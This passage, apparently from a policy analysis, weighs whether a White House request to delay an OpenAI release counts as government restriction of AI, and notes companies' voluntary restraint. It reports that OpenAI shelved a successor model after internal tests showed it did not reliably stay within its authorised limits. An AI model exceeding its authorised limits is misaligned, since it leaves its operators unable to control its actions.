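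Unlike the June directive, the request met the condition of coming before the initial release. But OpenAI could have refused it, so it may not count as a government restriction. If it does count, an event that the median expert gave a 25% chance of happening by 2028 happened within weeks of the survey. Otherwise, the question remains open, even though the White House got the delay it wanted.

Companies have also continued to limit their own releases. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions. It then shelved the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This supports the panellists who expected voluntary restraint to replace government action. A formal restriction would be more likely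 if a company refused a request like the one in June, or if the vetting system became compulsory.
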